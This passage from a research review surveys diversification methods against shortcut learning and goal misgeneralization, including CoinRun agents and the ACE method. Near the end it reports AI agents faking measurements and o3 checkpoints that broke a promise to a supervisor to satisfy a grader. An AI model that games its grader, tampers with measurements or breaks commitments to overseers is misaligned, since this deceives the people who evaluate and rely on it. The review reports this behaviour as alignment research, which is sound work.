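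On the paired digit and vehicle images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from each method's best ratio, and tuning the penalty's weight did not recover the loss. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. When the ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while sequential DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. The ranking of ratios for each method matches the theory, but the 30-point drop may be specific to artificial images.

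### Why disagreement guarantees nothing

Benoit and colleagues also proved that a large set of models can be diverse without containing a useful one. For N test examples with two classes, there can be 2N − 1 models that fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half the test examples, and are each no more than 50% accurate.

Four test examples are enough to show how this works. Suppose the correct labels are 0000, and seven models give these answers:

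0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001

Any two of these strings differ in at least two places, so the models are as diverse as the methods require. Each string contains at least two ones, so no model gets more than two of the four answers right. The general proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so one string can always be turned into the correct labels, and the other 2N − 1 are the unhelpful models.

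The proof assumes a model class flexible enough to give the test examples any labels, which is roughly true of large neural networks. It shows that such a set can exist, but not that training will produce it. In practice, finding useful rules depends on the network's inductive bias, and Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained network made a large difference.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which bird type and background are completely correlated in training. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. DivDis scored 70.5% with its best pretrained network and 49.4% with its second best, while D-BAT scored 67.7% and 57.2%. The best network differed between datasets.

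The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled data. Using one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet. Using the same labelled images but another unlabelled set, built to reverse the advantage, it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet.

Training more models did not make up for a worse network. With the second-best networks, using five models instead of two did not meaningfully improve results, and DivDis got worse with many more heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to optimise.

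### Direct comparisons with the gradient penalty

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with their own implementation of the original gradient method on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, using two heads or models for each. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for DivDis, 33.4% for the gradient method and 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks, so the gradient penalty brought no benefit.

The comparison favours DivDis. It used only two models, far fewer than the gradient method needed on the collages, and DivDis had access to unlabelled images in which bird and background vary separately. Lee and colleagues describe the gradient method as using unlabelled target data too, but its penalty needs only the training inputs. Part of the 49-point gap therefore comes from the extra images.

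Their collage experiments give a more mixed picture:

- On the original collages, DivDis with four heads averaged 73.5%, about the same as the published result for eight gradient-penalised networks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient method does better with up to 96 networks.
- When the gradient-penalised networks shared all but their final layers, they found only the MNIST digit, even with 32 of them. This is what the argument about duplicated features predicts.
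- On larger collages, 32 pixels square, 16 separate gradient-penalised networks also found only the digit, while DivDis with four heads still averaged about 73%.

Pagliardini and colleagues also implemented the gradient method with two classifiers, on images that pair two MNIST digits. The classifiers either learned both digits poorly or still relied mainly on the easier one. The researchers note that more classifiers might have helped.

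### Which findings apply to gradient diversity

Benoit and colleagues tested only DivDis and D-BAT, but their proof that diversity alone doesn't guarantee useful models also applies to diversity between gradients. A flexible enough network can be flat around every training image, which makes all the gradient dot products zero, and still label distant images in any way. A set of models can therefore have perpendicular gradients at the training points and still be useless.

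The original gradient method uses no unlabelled data, so it does not share this sensitivity to the spurious ratio, but the ratio could affect the on-manifold version in a different way. If shape and sky always matched in the unlabelled images too, the learned manifold would contain no direction in which one varies without the other, and the penalty would discourage the models from separating them. A modest share of exceptions might be enough to prevent this, since the manifold depends on which variations occur and not on an exact ratio, but the experiments did not vary that share.

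The on-manifold method also seems to depend on the pretrained network. On Camelyon17, the best accuracy with the full method ranged from 63.7% to 84.3% across ten networks that differed only in their random seeds.

On the collages, using more than two models did help. The original gradient method kept improving with dozens of networks, and even DivDis did better with four heads than with two. Benoit and colleagues found no such gain, but the datasets on which they tried more models do not have four separate features built into them, so their result may be weak evidence about tasks with many competing shortcuts.

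## What this offers against goal misgeneralization

A system that acts, unlike a classifier that only assigns labels, can learn a shortcut as its goal. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used reinforcement learning (RL) to train agents to choose actions that earn reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but at a random reachable place in the test levels. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

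Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent reached the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random reached it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in the original experiment, and more random placement reduced it further. The levels already varied widely in layout, but this did not help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

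To distinguish this failure from a loss of competence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some reward, p_agent(τ), and if it were following a fixed rule from observations to actions, p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). In a small simulated grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

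In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, if necessary after a little tuning. One of their agents had learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and collected a large negative reward. Random movement would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

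### The analogy with shortcuts

Running right corresponds to the blue sky in the bird example, and reaching the coin corresponds to the bird's shape. Training diverse models would solve the problem if four premises held:

1. Training rewards the two goals equally.
2. Learning favours the simpler goal.
3. Training a diverse set of models produces at least one with the intended goal.
4. Someone can recognise that model.

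In CoinRun the two goals earn the same reward in training, so more levels of the same kind cannot separate them. But goals can also misgeneralize when they earn different rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it needed only half of them. In such cases the reward contains some information about the right goal, so more varied training may be enough, and diverse models are most useful when the two goals are completely correlated in training.

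The evidence that learning favours the simpler goal is suggestive. In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which fits a preference for colour over shape. However, there is no accepted measure of a goal's simplicity comparable to the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary, so it is easy to call whichever goal the agent learned the simpler one. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn goals they can achieve more often than the intended one, such as collecting keys. This reason is separate from simplicity and has no obvious counterpart in ordinary classification.

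Even a single agent can learn two different proxies. The CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses actions, had learnt to move right, while its critic, which estimates future reward, had learnt to value the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it every one of the 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall.

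### Diverse reward functions instead of diverse agents

There seems to be no published test of the gradient-alignment penalty on an RL agent or a language model. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied a diversification method to RL.

The penalty may also be a poor fit for agents. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right both have to avoid the same monsters and lava, so their actions should depend on many of the same pixels in the same way. The penalty would discourage this similarity, even though both agents need those skills. Two agents could also satisfy the penalty by using different pixels of the end wall, without either seeking the coin.

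Armstrong and colleagues, who cite both Teney and colleagues and DivDis, instead looked for different reward functions that fit the same training data. They call their method ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. On CoinRun it worked as follows:

1. Train an agent on the usual levels and record which situations earned a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, and save the images from the first 50 time steps without any reward information.
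3. Use ACE to find two reward functions that fit the training rewards but differ on the new images. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other reaching the coin.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each function and ask which is correct. The answer is one bit of information.
5. Train the agent further on the new levels with the chosen function supplying the reward.

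They also trained a "prudent" agent, which skips the question and maximises the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Coin reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Images and one human choice | 71.70% |

This is direct evidence that diversification can recover an intended goal. In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, so it is hard to know how many misses came from a lack of skill. The prudent agent's approach also depends on the two goals being compatible. An agent can often fetch the coin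 and then run right, but an average is little help when achieving one goal prevents the other.

The same group's company, Aligned AI, released a simpler benchmark called HappyFaces. Its images show a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. The face and the word always match in the labelled images, while the unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. The company's own method classified 92.5% of the test images correctly when the face and the word conflicted in only 10% of the unlabelled images.

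One commenter objected that the benchmark tests clustering more than generalisation to new conditions. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled images to identify the two groups where face and word match. The two ways of assigning the remaining groups to "happy" and "sad" then give the two classifiers. The objection seems right about what the benchmark measures, since an algorithm could pass without having anything like a goal. The commenter doubted that this simple method would win, because its clustering step ignores the labels. Aligned AI replied that it intended the benchmark as a toy model of detecting when features stop being correlated in a deployed system.

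### Selective disagreement

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE for classifiers. It has two heads and, like DivDis, uses unlabelled examples from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. For each unlabelled example, it calculates the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, and the probability of the reverse. It then selects the examples with the highest probability of each pattern and trains the heads to give those opposite answers more confidently. It does not train the heads to disagree on the other examples.

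The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled examples where the two features disagree. When one feature is the intended one, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio of Benoit and colleagues. With a batch of 64 unlabelled images and a bound of 10%, ACE selects three images for each pattern of disagreement. DivDis and D-BAT each suit one mix rate, whereas ACE only requires the true rate for each pattern to be at least as high as its bound. When this holds, a pair of heads that has learned the two features correctly has no loss on the unlabelled data, though other pairs may also have none.

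On six image and text datasets with complete correlation, Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. A bound of 0.1 worked best when the true rate was 0.1, and a bound of 0.5 worked best at true rates of 0.5 and above but poorly at lower ones. They also tested the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where the training set contains some exceptions to the correlation. The table gives accuracies in percent. They used oracle data to match each head to a feature.

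| Method | Bird type | Background | Bird type, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

With the higher bound, ACE and DivDis identify birds about equally well, given that DivDis's worst-group score varied by 8.1 points between runs. But ACE's other head clearly learned the background much better than DivDis's did, which matters if people are to choose between two recognisable rules. Daniels and colleagues also tuned ACE without labels from the test conditions, which addresses part of the criticism of oracle selection.

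They then applied ACE to two small language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B, to detect measurement tampering. In this task, several measurements indicate whether an outcome was good. The measurements are accurate on trusted examples, but an AI agent may have faked them on the others. ACE came within one point of the best specialised method on one dataset. On the other, it beat the two baselines by a wide margin but not the specialised method. It beat DivDis on both. Choosing a head required no labelled examples, but it did require outside information, namely that faking occurs only when the real outcome is bad. When the two heads disagree, the one that predicts "bad" is therefore the one that tracks the real outcome.

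Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limitations of ACE. It is sensitive to the bound, and their rule for choosing the bound relied partly on oracle information. The heads can also learn to disagree about something unrelated to either intended feature, the weakness that Benoit and colleagues proved for diversity in general.

### Training on high-regret levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different remedy, which changes the training levels and needs only one agent. It starts from the fact that ordinary RL maximises average reward. Suppose the reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour in 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may never correct it.

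Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent gets there. In minimax training, an adversary selects levels with high regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent ignores the intended goal, the levels that reveal this have high regret and become more common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its reward in deployment will be within ε of the best possible, as long as the adversary can select every relevant level and the agent observes which level it is in.

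They tested practical approximations in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best one worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it required calculating the exact best reward for each level. In a world with keys and chests, a method that had to estimate this reward did worse than standard training.

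Minimax regret needs a correct reward on levels where the goals call for different behaviour, whereas ACE needs only images from those levels and a person to choose between the candidates. This makes ACE better suited to cases where developers can observe the new conditions but cannot score behaviour in them.

### Recognising the intended goal

Input gradients show which parts of an image affect an agent's output, but not what the agent pursues. An agent's actions may depend on a monster because it avoids monsters, or on a coin because the coin marks the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues calculated the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the pixels. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, and enemies and saws sometimes stood out. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, and the gradients could not rule out that the coin mattered. Comparing the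 critic's values for images with and without a visible coin was more informative, because the coin made no discernible difference. Only watching the actor revealed that it would run through the wall.

A behavioural test can identify the right agent if the candidates behave differently in it, as they do when the coin is moved. If they behave alike in every available test, choosing between them by score is no better than guessing.

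Current language models may present this harder case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act on what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, seeking the grader's reward and serving the user lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

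To separate the two, the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints from the RL training of o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

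Widening the training distribution, the usual remedy, may fail here because a model that correctly predicts the grader will also score well on the new examples. Minimax regret has the same weakness if it calculates regret from the grader's scores. Output disagreement would need unlabelled prompts on which the two kinds of model answer differently, and these may be rare if the models treat every prompt as potentially graded.

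Changing a model's beliefs about the grader plays a similar role to moving the coin. Developers could in principle use it to choose among diverse models by keeping the one whose behaviour changes least in the grader's favour, but Højmark and colleagues did not try this. Their measurement requires two fine-tuned copies of each candidate, and its results apply only to the kinds of task tested. The documents can also affect behaviour in unintended ways. Both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the unmodified model, perhaps because training on so much text about honesty made it more salient.
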